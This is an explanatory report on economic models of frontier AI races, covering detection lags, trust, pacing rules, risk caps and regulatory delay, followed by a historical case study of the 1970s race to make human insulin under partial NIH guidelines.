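With faster detection the companies do stop, but they may go past the upper bound while each waits for the other. A company that holds out gains only what it can earn before its rival notices a stop, while the joint delay steadily harms both. The expected overshoot is therefore of the same order as the mean lag, so halving a short lag roughly halves the bound on the overshoot. The proof requires the hazard to level off eventually, but the hazard in the worked example keeps rising. In that example, going six months past year 5 would add about a 5% chance of disaster.

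### When a company doubts its rival

The outlook is worse if each company thinks the other might never stop, whatever it sees. Suppose the race has reached the point where two sensible companies would both want to stop. One could stop first and hope the other follows, or both could stop on an agreed date. With an agreed date, each would be tempted to keep going until the other had visibly stopped.

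Trust here means the probability each company gives to its rival being willing to stop. The results fall into three zones.

- **Low trust:** every equilibrium is a race that never ends.
- **Medium trust:** the companies may stop together on an agreed date, but they may also race forever, because neither is willing to go first.
- **High trust:** going first is worthwhile if the rival is otherwise likely to hold out. Two willing companies might still race forever, but the chance of this shrinks with the square of the odds that a rival is willing.

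Faster detection helps a company that stops first, because its rival responds sooner. But it also means a company loses less by breaking an agreed date and waiting for proof, which can make early stopping harder. The rates in the table are those from the example with a hazard of 1, and each company is assumed to believe there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is willing to stop.

| Mean detection lag | Possible outcomes |
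|---|---|
| 4 years | Both stop immediately, or both race forever |
| 2 years | Both race forever |
| 1 year | Both race forever |
| 3 months | One may stop first; two willing companies race forever with a probability of at most 56% |

An 8.3% chance that the rival will follow is enough only because the hazard is so high that racing is worth little. With the gentler rates, a company would stop first only if it gave its rival at least a 44% chance of following when the mean lag is a year, 38% when it is three months, and 36% even with instant detection. Monitoring can therefore reduce the trust companies need but cannot remove the need for it.

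The harmful effect of faster detection also requires long lags. Faster detection moves companies from medium to low trust only when the mean lag exceeds about 13 months with the first set of rates, or nearly five years with the second. The effect is therefore a weak objection to a reporting rule for companies that already learn about each other within months.

Amodei's answer at Davos fits this part of the model best. He trusted Hassabis to reciprocate but doubted that foreign rivals would. It is also harder to verify that a company has stopped when it is in another country.

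### What the model leaves out

With perfect observation, the upper bound also holds for more than two companies. But the more rivals a company has, the harder it is to trust that all of them would stop if it did. If each of four rivals had an independent 90% chance of following, the chance that all four would follow would be about 66%.

Real companies also disagree about the hazard. Suppose a careful, honest company in the worked example believed that the hazard was half its true level. If its rival stopped in year 5, it would continue alone until about year 7.5, and the chance of a disaster by then would be 43%.

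The hazard might also persist after development stops, for instance because existing systems are dangerous. Stopping would not remove this risk, so a company compares the gain from scaling with the risk that scaling would add. If the existing risk is severe, the company has less future profit to protect and may race for longer.

Finally, real pauses can end. Axios reports that a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, led OpenAI to pause its training. When companies can restart, the upper bound no longer applies. The threat of a rival resuming could keep a race going past the bound or persuade both companies to stop well before it.

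### Companies that can slow down and speed up again

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant rate, slower than a company's full speed. There is danger only when the leading company's capability exceeds the level that safety research can handle. Pacing here means developing exactly as fast as safety research advances.

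Suppose, for illustration, that safety advances at half of full speed, so companies that pace themselves also move at half speed. At full speed, a company's own progress raises its profit by 40% a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 20%. If both race instead, each company's profit grows 10 percentage points a year faster, which is half of 40 − 20. If the hazard is constant and below 10% a year, both companies prefer racing, so permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium.

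Against a rival that races regardless, a company that slows to the pace of safety gives up half of 40, or 20 points a year. If the hazard is above 20%, slowing down is still worthwhile, so racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium. Between 10% and 20%, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The companies would prefer the pacing equilibrium, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's own examples from this range, a company slightly ahead of a rival that will not slow down loses about 1.5% of its expected profit by trying to pace, which is enough to keep it racing.

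Companies facing a high enough hazard can therefore pace themselves without a government, and faster safety research lowers the hazard at which they will do so. This is a reason not to assume that every race needs a regulator. But the companies in the model count only their own lost profits. They would race at a hazard of 9% a year, which few members of the public would accept. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the losses to society.

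Companies usually have better models internally than they have released. Suppose each company can see only the other's released models, and every model is released after a fixed lag. A company that secretly switches from pacing to full speed then builds a lead of half a year for each year of lag before its rival can respond. With the rates above and a discount rate of 30%, the longest lag at which pacing can last is as follows.

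| Hazard when capability is ahead of safety | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | None |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | 3.1 years |
| 20% or more | Any length |

The lag matters most when the hazard is barely high enough for pacing to be possible. A company could shorten the lag by committing to reveal its internal progress, perhaps through an embedded evaluator, who is an outside assessor with ongoing access like an employee's. In this model, greater visibility never makes pacing harder, because each company is certain that the other is rational.

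### How people behaved in an experimental race

Both models assume that companies calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* studied how people behave in a simpler race. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them to play rival companies. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned the player 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the opponent did. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and a tie split the prize. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose with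 the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players could see each other's last choice, position, earnings and accumulated risk.

Neither of the two predictions the researchers registered in advance held up. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60% (the difference was 0.03 standard deviations). Attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict behaviour. A group facing a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The signs of the estimates indicate more Unsafe choices at 10%, although a figure caption states the reverse.

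The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34% (*p* = 0.048). That would move someone from choosing Unsafe 50% of the time to 57%. Without an adjustment for the participant's first choice, the increase was 27% and no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.11). After a participant had chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the direction reversed, and being further behind was associated with about 16% lower odds of choosing Unsafe.

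The opponent's behaviour was a stronger predictor. If the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the odds that a participant would choose it too were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. These are associations and not necessarily causal effects, because each choice also reflects everything that happened earlier in the race.

The evidence that people copy a rival's haste is therefore better than the evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. The players could see nearly everything about each other and still often chose Unsafe, so visibility does not produce caution when haste is rewarded. However, each player's choices put only that player at risk. Neither could cause a disaster that ruined both, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models, the shared interest in avoiding such a disaster is what makes stopping possible. Online participants playing for points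 may also behave differently from a company's board.

### What a regulator could supply

Neither model includes a government, so any conclusion about regulation is an inference from the models. A regulator could change three things that matter in them.

Mandatory reporting of large training runs and internal capabilities would shorten the detection lag. Inspection would let a company check that a rival had really stopped, and could show in advance whether the rival was prepared to stop. Penalties would lower the gain from continuing. In the worked example with a fixed prize, charging each company 6% of the value of its future profits for every further year of development would reduce the gain from 10% to 4%. The upper bound would then fall from year 5 to year 2, and the chance of a disaster from 22% to 4%.

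Companies can arrange some reporting and inspection themselves, but penalizing a rival that refuses to take part generally requires a government. The penalty also has to be large enough to change the rival's behavior. Penalties alone may not be enough, since raising the maximum risk of losing everything from 60% to 90% in the experiment barely changed people's choices.

Staff at the leading companies have asked for help of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported on a July statement that called on Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune that the signatories did not want a pause. In the models' terms, they wanted companies to be able to observe and trust one another before they needed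 to stop.

The same example gives a rough idea of how regulatory delay affects the chance of a disaster. Suppose a common rule eventually makes both companies stop. The table shows the total chance of a disaster for two pairs of companies. One pair can see and trust each other, and would stop in year 5 without a rule. The other pair would never stop on their own.

| Rule takes effect | Would stop in year 5 | Would never stop |
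|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 4% | 4% |
| Year 4 | 15% | 15% |
| Year 6 | 22% | 30% |
| Year 8 | 22% | 47% |
| Year 10 | 22% | 63% |

Delaying the rule from year 2 to year 4 adds 11 percentage points of risk for both pairs. After year 5, further delay adds no risk if the companies can stop by themselves, but about 8 points a year if they cannot. A legislature too divided to limit development could therefore prevent much of the later risk by passing a narrower law on reporting and inspection, if the law gave the companies enough confidence in each other to stop.

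These figures may understate the harm from delay, because *Racing to Ruin* assumes that companies develop at a fixed speed. Real companies might speed up to get ahead of a rule they know is coming.

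## How much a common rule would slow three racing companies: a calibrated model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that choose how fast to develop AI, and calculates how much a single rule binding all three would slow them. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the speed of development is fixed.

Each company uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, picks a constant share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do, and better AI makes research faster.

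Using a model of a given capability adds hazard every month, and each step to a stronger model adds more. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both kinds of hazard. A year of research at the usual rate removes almost two thirds of the hazard at every later stage. A company that slows down therefore has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the hazard at that level.

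A catastrophe at any company destroys the future value of all three. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize, and a company improves its chances by arriving early. A company a year ahead of both rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

### The proposal behind the inputs

Several of Gan's numbers come from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The paper suggests four ways for the US government to slow American companies.

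| Measure | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to outside customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for safety research | Safety research is hard to tell from capability research, so companies would have to publish it |
| Older models for AI research | Only models at least nine months old may help | Auditors must decide what counts as research |
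| Cap on assessed risk | Under 1% existential risk per company per month | Assessments are subjective, and companies would put pressure on the assessors |

The project considers the cap the best of these if a government can carry it out well. Embedded evaluators would estimate each company's future risk, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates. In the worked example, three companies going at full speed take 18 months to get through takeoff, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The cap reduces that chance to about 40%. Even with a limit of 1% a month, three companies that each ran that risk for 18 months would together have a 42% chance of disaster.

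The project gave these figures only as examples, and its members disagree about the cap. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the project's own blog, that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors might approve models on weak grounds or slow development too late.

### Why the companies go faster than they would together

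Gan asks how much hazard another month of delay must remove to be worthwhile. When a common rule binds all the companies, one of them still wins the prize, so the only cost of a month's delay is receiving profits a month later. Gan puts that cost at 0.25%, so the companies should slow down until another month would remove only 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard.

A company acting alone also pays 0.25%, plus about 2.5% for its reduced chance of the prize. Its delay makes only one of the three development efforts safer, so it gets a third of the benefit. It accepts the month only if the same delay by all three would remove at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3 points. In general, the threshold is

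*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the sensitivity of the prize to arrival dates, and *π* the prize's share of the industry's total value.

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
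| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The first row is an input, because Gan chose the prize's sensitivity to arrival dates so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. The model's result is the comparison with the common rule, which here is the research share that would maximize the three companies' combined profit.

That rule delays the end of takeoff by 51 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so a government worried about China might allow only the delay in the second row. Lifland (2026) similarly argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so would probably require an international agreement.

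### From research share to arrival date

In the model, research speed rises with the square root of the computing power that goes into it. Since computing power doubles every six months, research capacity at a constant share doubles every twelve. If *x* is the research share in percent and *T* the length of takeoff in months, then

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

The last bracket equals 1.83. If every company halves its research share to 25%, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83 = 3.59, and *T* is 22.1 months. Halving research therefore adds only about four months. The delay is small partly because the research share enters the equation under a square root, and partly because a slower company has more computing power when it reaches the later stages.

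The formula also gives the research share for a known *T*. If *T* is 69, the left-hand side is 53.8. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 1.83 gives 28.9, whose square is 835. The research share is then 50/835, or 0.06%, which agrees with Gan's figure.

A rule this strict would amount to a near halt for several years. A company following it would take until month 58 to put as much computing power into research as a racing company does on the first day. The 69-month figure depends on total computing power growing almost 2,900-fold in the meantime. If companies that could not use new chips for research bought fewer of them, takeoff would last longer.

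Actual proposals are milder. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest capping capability research at 15% of computing power from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Gan's formula gives a delay of about seven months if the 15% limit starts when AI has automated coding. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up something more durable.

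### How much of the gap the prize explains

Racing companies go too fast because they compete for the prize and because each ignores the harm its speed does to the other two. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, they would put 0.33% of their computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. That is 91% of the way to the result under the common rule.

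If the companies instead still competed for the prize but each counted the whole hazard from its own research, they would put 3.1% into research, and the chance would fall to 33%. Removing the prize after that would close only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the prize closes 65% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every private gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large.

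Gan set the strength of the contest to reproduce an assumed speed, so these percentages do not measure what drives real companies. They do suggest that a government could remove much of the risk by addressing either cause, for example through liability if the companies could pay for the harm.

### Measures that fall short of a common rule

Requiring safety research without limiting speed achieves much less. When every company must give 25% of its computing power to safety but may still race, all three put the other 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1%. (The 5.8% in the table assumes a 5% safety share.) Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, not to slow the race. But the 53.6% may be too high, because the companies in the model earn nothing from customers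 during takeoff. Real companies need that revenue and would probably not put all their remaining computing power into research.

The two kinds of requirement work much better together. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same model of takeoff to different rules. When 7.7% of computing power goes to capability research and 25% to safety, takeoff lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 16%, compared with 47% when safety gets 5%.

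If only one company cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, which delays them by only two months under the arrival formula. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is about 27% of what a common rule would achieve, and most of it comes from the restrained company's own work becoming safer, since the chance would fall to about 61% even if the rivals did not react.

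In theory, complete openness could replace the rule. If every company published its capability findings immediately, each company's research would move all of them forward and none could get ahead, so they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could read whatever was published.

### The number of competitors

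More companies make the race faster. With two companies, Gan finds a research share of 11% and a 53% chance of catastrophe. With four or five, the share reaches its maximum of 95% and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of companies. If each company adds its own hazard instead, companies may do less research as the industry grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

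Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In their model, companies share a fixed pool of resources, and when more companies split it, they shift resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

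The critical number also affects whether limits on chips reduce the danger. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few companies, the added resources can also lead to enough extra safety work to make AGI less dangerous. In that case, restricting computing power could increase the danger.

The two models differ on voluntary restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if one company can credibly commit to caution. In Gan's model with three companies, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a company's other value, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline sets this ratio at exactly three, where a small act of restraint has no effect on rivals and a large one slows them.

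Competition can also lead companies to delay releasing AI. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when companies release AI rather than how fast they develop it. The advantage of being first can lead companies to release AI too early, but they may also wait to learn from a rival's experience.

### How far the result depends on the inputs

The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed is at the high end of published estimates, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, so Gan repeats the calculation with 25%. The common rule then allows 0.72% for research and leaves a 3.8% chance of catastrophe, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. By the arrival formula, takeoff would last about 48 months, so the calculation still supports a long delay. The prize explains 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second. When the chance of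 catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed racing speed, because impatience and indifference to rivals' losses would already make companies go faster.

The fit also fails if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months. The same total danger is then concentrated in a shorter time, so hurrying through it avoids more exposure. If Gan keeps the original strength of contest, companies facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put the maximum into research. The common rule would still stretch takeoff to more than 60 months.

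Gan's model largely leaves out the public. Including the benefits people would get from better AI would favour a faster pace, and including everything they would lose in a catastrophe would favour a slower one. The model also assumes that the companies discount the future at only 3% a year, and more impatient companies would agree on a shorter delay.

Another problem with a cap on risk is that the government must set it before anyone knows how productive safety research is. In Gan's companion paper, a cap of about 1.6% per company per month requires takeoff to last at least 17 months, even if all computing power goes to safety research. If that research is half as productive as assumed, the minimum is 34 months. A government that had promised to delay development by no more than a year would have only 30 months, so it would have to break either that promise or the cap.

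### What a late rule would miss

The racing model does not simulate a rule that starts midway, because each company keeps the same research share throughout. The harm from delaying a rule has to be inferred from the full-speed path, on which capability reaches its midpoint only in month 15 and three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months.

Gan's companion paper does consider late pauses, though for a single developer. Let *A* be the cumulative hazard still ahead, *w* the monthly hazard of standing still, and *m* the rate at which safety research lowers the hazard during the pause. A pause of *d* months changes cumulative hazard by

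−(1 − e^(−*md*)) × (*A* − *w*/*m*).

If the developer pauses for 12 months, moves its research computing power into safety, and then continues along its original path, *m* is 0.186. In month 15, *A* is 1.05 and *w* is 0.051, so the pause removes 0.94 of cumulative hazard and adds 0.25. The total falls from 1.39 to 0.70, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 50%. The table applies the same formula to other dates.

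| Pause begins | Capability reached | Chance of catastrophe by then | Total chance with the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Month 6 | 10% | 4% | 19% |
| Month 12 | 29% | 15% | 31% |
| Month 15 | 49% | 29% | 50% |
| Month 16 | 60% | 38% | 63% |
| Month 17 | 75% | 52% | 81% |
| Never | 100% | 75% | 75% |

Waiting a year adds 16 percentage points of risk, and waiting another four months adds 32 more. A pause that starts after about month 16.7 makes things worse, because the developer spends a year with a very dangerous model in use and little future hazard remains for the new knowledge to reduce. A late rule might still help if it also made companies take that model out of use, or if the danger continued after takeoff.

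The AI Futures Project thinks time late in takeoff is more valuable because smarter AI can help with safety research. In Gan's test of this idea, pausing at once is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive over the period. If half of what researchers learn early also becomes useless for later models, the best time to start a pause is about month 9, but waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points more than pausing at once.

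The table counts months from when AI automates coding, which the project members' median estimates place between 2027 and 2030. A legislature that introduced a bill on that day and moved as fast as California did with SB 53 would have a rule in month 12. One that took three years would finish 18 months after takeoff had ended. Companies that saw the rule coming could also speed up. By the arrival formula, if they put 95% of their computing power into research from the start, they would complete takeoff in 14.6 months, before a rule due in month 15 arrived.

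## An earlier race under divided rules: insulin from recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1978

Gan's common rule binds every company at once, but the American scientists who raced to make human insulin in the 1970s worked under a rule that bound only some of them, while Congress argued about extending it to the rest. At the time, diabetics relied on insulin from cattle and pigs. Recombinant DNA technology, which joins DNA from different organisms, offered a way to make human insulin by putting the human gene for it into bacteria. Some biologists feared that the technique might also create bacteria that would escape from the laboratory and spread harmful genes.

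### From a voluntary pause to federal guidelines

In 1970 Paul Berg of Stanford proposed inserting DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria, but he dropped the experiment after another biologist telephoned to object. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, new discoveries soon overtook the pause. One, by Berg's student Janet Mertz, made DNA much easier to join. By 1973 other scientists were cloning genes (copying them in bacteria).

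In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a moratorium on certain experiments until scientists could assess the hazards. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, to draw up guidelines. About 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules. An NIH advisory committee adopted their draft as interim rules on the day the meeting ended, seven months after the call for a moratorium. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan wrote that he knew of no violations of the voluntary moratorium.

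The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, close to ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, the equivalent of a military biological warfare laboratory. Scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that were less likely to survive outside the laboratory (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977). The NIH director had to certify each type of plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries a gene into a bacterium. But the guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money for this research, so a company spending its own money could ignore them.

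### A city that acted and a Congress that did not

Some people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is, were not satisfied with the guidelines. The city banned recombinant DNA research and lifted the ban in early 1977, after a citizens' committee had investigated and residents and the council were convinced that the research was safe. Several other local governments also imposed moratoria.

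By March 1977 members of Congress had introduced two bills to regulate the research, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. The Environmental Law Reporter described a near consensus that some federal law would come, with its scope and strictness still undecided, but none of the bills passed.

One reason was that scientists changed their minds about the danger. The journalist Walter Sullivan noted in *Legislative the Laboratories* that a bill was advancing just as some of the people who had first raised the alarm became convinced the work was safe. In June 1977, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, 137 delegates to a scientific conference signed a letter opposing Senator Edward Kennedy's bill. Researchers had also shown that bacteria exchange genes in nature, and the first cloned genes drew attention to the technology's benefits.

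Political division was another reason. Many scientists wanted a federal law to override stricter local rules, but Kennedy opposed giving the federal government total control. In June 1978, the Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that Senate aides expected the bill to fail without some kind of override. Federal preemption now divides politicians over state AI laws in the same way. By then, Kennedy and Senator Adlai Stevenson III had asked the health secretary to apply the guidelines to everyone under an existing public health law, but the secretary's department opposed the idea.

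### A plasmid used too soon in San Francisco

Three teams led the race for human insulin. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the laboratories of William Rutter and Howard Goodman began with the rat insulin gene. Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Goodman's laboratory, wanted to use pBR322, a new plasmid that was easier to work with than the alternatives.

| Date in 1977 | Event |
|---|---|
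| January 15–17 | The NIH committee provisionally approves pBR322. Ullrich hears that he can use it and starts work. |
| February 4 | Ullrich learns that the NIH director has not yet certified it. |
| March 2 | Ullrich confirms that he has cloned the rat insulin gene. |
| March 19 | By the group's account, Ullrich destroys the bacteria. |
| April 18 | The NIH certifies another plasmid, pMB9. |
| May 9 | Rutter submits a paper to *Science* that describes the work as done with pMB9. |
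| July 7 | The NIH certifies pBR322. |
| September 30 | *Science* reveals the violation. |

The first cloning had taken about six weeks, yet the group submitted its paper three weeks after the NIH certified pMB9. Other scientists questioned how the group had worked so fast under the guidelines, according to the Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977). A Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. In a 1995 patent case, a trial judge found that the paper's data came from pBR322, and that the researchers had knowingly kept using the results after learning the plasmid was uncertified. The judge concluded that this made the patent unenforceable, but an appeals court later rejected that conclusion because the choice of plasmid would not have mattered to a patent examiner.

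The violation probably began as a mistake. Ullrich heard about the approval by telephone, and a colleague working on growth hormone made the same error. Competition better explains what happened after February 4. The trial judge found that commercial interests had driven the continued use of the results. In notes of a call to Genentech, a start-up also pursuing insulin, Goodman wrote: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

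Regulatory delay increased the temptation. A team that obeyed the guidelines would have had to wait three months for pMB9 or more than five for pBR322. The NIH committee met quarterly, and the office that ran the system admitted it was badly understaffed. The wait did not make this experiment safer. Tests available in May showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest combinations, and Cook-Deegan considers pMB9 less safe and technically inferior.

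### Abroad for containment, or free to work at home

After cloning the rat gene, scientists still had to obtain the human gene and get bacteria to produce human insulin from it. The guidelines required P4 containment for work with natural human genes, and very few laboratories had it.

Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard got bacteria to make rat insulin in 1978, and Biogen, another start-up, then paid for an attempt at human insulin. Gilbert and three colleagues flew to Porton Down, a military research centre in England, where they had a month to work. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) attributed the trip to less strict British regulations. In an interview, the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert instead says he went because his group could use a P4 laboratory there, where they had to shower on the way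 in and out and had gas masks available. This fits Stern (1995), *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, which describes suitable laboratories as extremely hard to get into.

The group thought it had found the human gene, but back home it discovered that it had isolated rat insulin DNA left on its glass plates by earlier experiments, as Gilbert explains in the DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert*.

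Ullrich went to a laboratory in France owned by Eli Lilly, the main American insulin producer, because containment rules there were slightly looser. His materials were contaminated on the journey. Stern concludes that Ullrich would not have beaten Genentech even if the work had gone well. Ullrich soon left UCSF to join Genentech.

Herbert Boyer, a UCSF biologist, and Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist, had founded Genentech in 1976. The company contracted with Keiichi Itakura and Arthur Riggs at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles, who built genes from commercially available chemicals. The NIH guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so Genentech could work in a leased warehouse with minimal precautions. Biogen and Lilly paid for the Harvard and UCSF attempts at human insulin, but both universities were still bound by the guidelines because they took NIH grants.

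Insulin consists of two chains of amino acids, A and B. The team synthesized a gene for each and inserted them into bacteria separately. The bacteria produced each chain attached to a much larger bacterial protein. The team had to cut the chains free and purify them before joining the two, and succeeded on August 24, 1978.

### What rules, technique and luck each contributed

The guidelines slowed work on natural human genes. Two teams had to travel abroad, and Gilbert's group at Harvard had only one month in a borrowed laboratory. The contaminated plates were bad luck, but the guidelines made the contamination more damaging because the group could not repeat the experiment at home.

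Genentech's freedom would have helped little without Itakura's technique. An earlier artificial gene had taken 24 postdoctoral researchers nine years, and Itakura reduced the time for synthesis from years to weeks. The insulin gene's small size also helped. After Genentech's success, Gilbert said in the Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978) that the California method was inefficient and would work only for small genes, while his own could make proteins of any size. Gilbert was a rival and had reason to criticize the method, but it was in fact limited to small genes at the time.

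The teams also organized their work differently. Genentech had a single commercial goal, while university laboratories had students to train and scientific questions to answer. Gilbert first gave the cloning work to a graduate student, who made little progress. A more experienced researcher then took over, and within six months the group had rat insulin. Stern attributes Genentech's win mainly to its focus on one product.

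Without the guidelines, Harvard would still have had only a few months between making rat insulin and Genentech's success. It might have won, and Stern thinks success at Porton Down could have brought a near tie. But even then, Harvard would have been much further than Genentech from a saleable product. The guidelines probably reduced Harvard's chances without deciding the race.

### How partial rules change a race

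Uneven coverage gives an advantage to whoever is outside the rule, as in the prisoner's dilemma where only developer A is liable for the fine. Uneven coverage can also leave a government knowing less about what developers are doing. Cook-Deegan describes how a long federal refusal to fund research on in vitro fertilization moved the work to private clinics. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the government had lost its most direct way to influence that research.

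The advantage can be small if a company cares more about other things than about the rule. Cambridge kept strict local rules on recombinant DNA after it lifted its ban, yet Biogen had a laboratory there. *Asilomar Goes Underground* reports that in 1982 the company was negotiating with the city over a pilot plant at 100 times the scale the rules allowed.

Developers also have an incentive to choose methods and places that a rule does not cover. Ullrich's trip to France is a clear example. Genentech's use of synthetic DNA is weaker evidence, because Itakura and Riggs were already building genes before the company hired them, and had asked the NIH itself to fund their next project. The university teams preferred natural genes because they could learn more about biology from them. The guidelines gave Genentech's method an advantage, whether or not anyone chose it for that reason.

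The prospect of legislation can make developers follow a rule that does not bind them. Cook-Deegan finds that privately funded scientists generally followed the NIH guidelines, partly because a breach could damage public trust and threaten the research. Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH director, thought scientists who disliked his committee should consider the alternative Congress had in mind.

However, fear of Congress cannot explain all of this compliance, because Genentech and Lilly were still voluntarily sending production plans to the NIH committee around 1980, after the bills had lost momentum. Irving Johnson, in *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology*, writes that work on the product began before there were federal guidelines for large-scale production, and describes the steps taken to make such work acceptable. A company may have wanted an official review because it had no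 rule to cite. AI developers may have similarly mixed motives for making voluntary commitments.

Pending legislation also gives a developer a reason to hide a mistake. Rutter testified that he told an NIH official about the uncertified plasmid by telephone, in a way meant to avoid a formal disclosure. Cook-Deegan thinks Congress might have passed a stricter law if the news had come out in spring 1977.

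### Where the comparison with AI fails

The insulin teams were small. Time's *With a little help from E. coli* credits the success to two teams of five, and Genentech's *Cloning Insulin* reports that the company had twelve employees when it joined the race. Gilbert's group could fly to England with its laboratory equipment in its luggage. A frontier AI developer needs large data centers, which are harder to move beyond a government's reach.

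The hazard also proved lower than many scientists had feared, so the failure of the bills did little harm. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, a former member of the NIH committee, estimates that Asilomar and the committee set research back by two or three years at most, and considers the early caution reasonable given what scientists knew. Fredrickson adds that the Asilomar restrictions made it harder to find out how large the risks were. Acemoglu and Lensman raise the same problem when they suggest limited early experiments. But the good outcome is not evidence that AI is equally safe. If recombinant bacteria had been as dangerous as people feared, the exemption for private companies could have been disastrous.

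Most funding for recombinant DNA research in the 1970s was federal, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines without a new law. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, discovered through a freedom of information request that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for the experiments of Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist who publicly called the dangers imaginary. His grants for this research were on hold for five months while Harvard and the NIH investigated, and both concluded that he had followed the safety rules. Frontier AI developers depend mainly on private investment and sales, so a rule that applied only to recipients of research grants would not bind most of them, just as the NIH guidelines did not bind Genentech.

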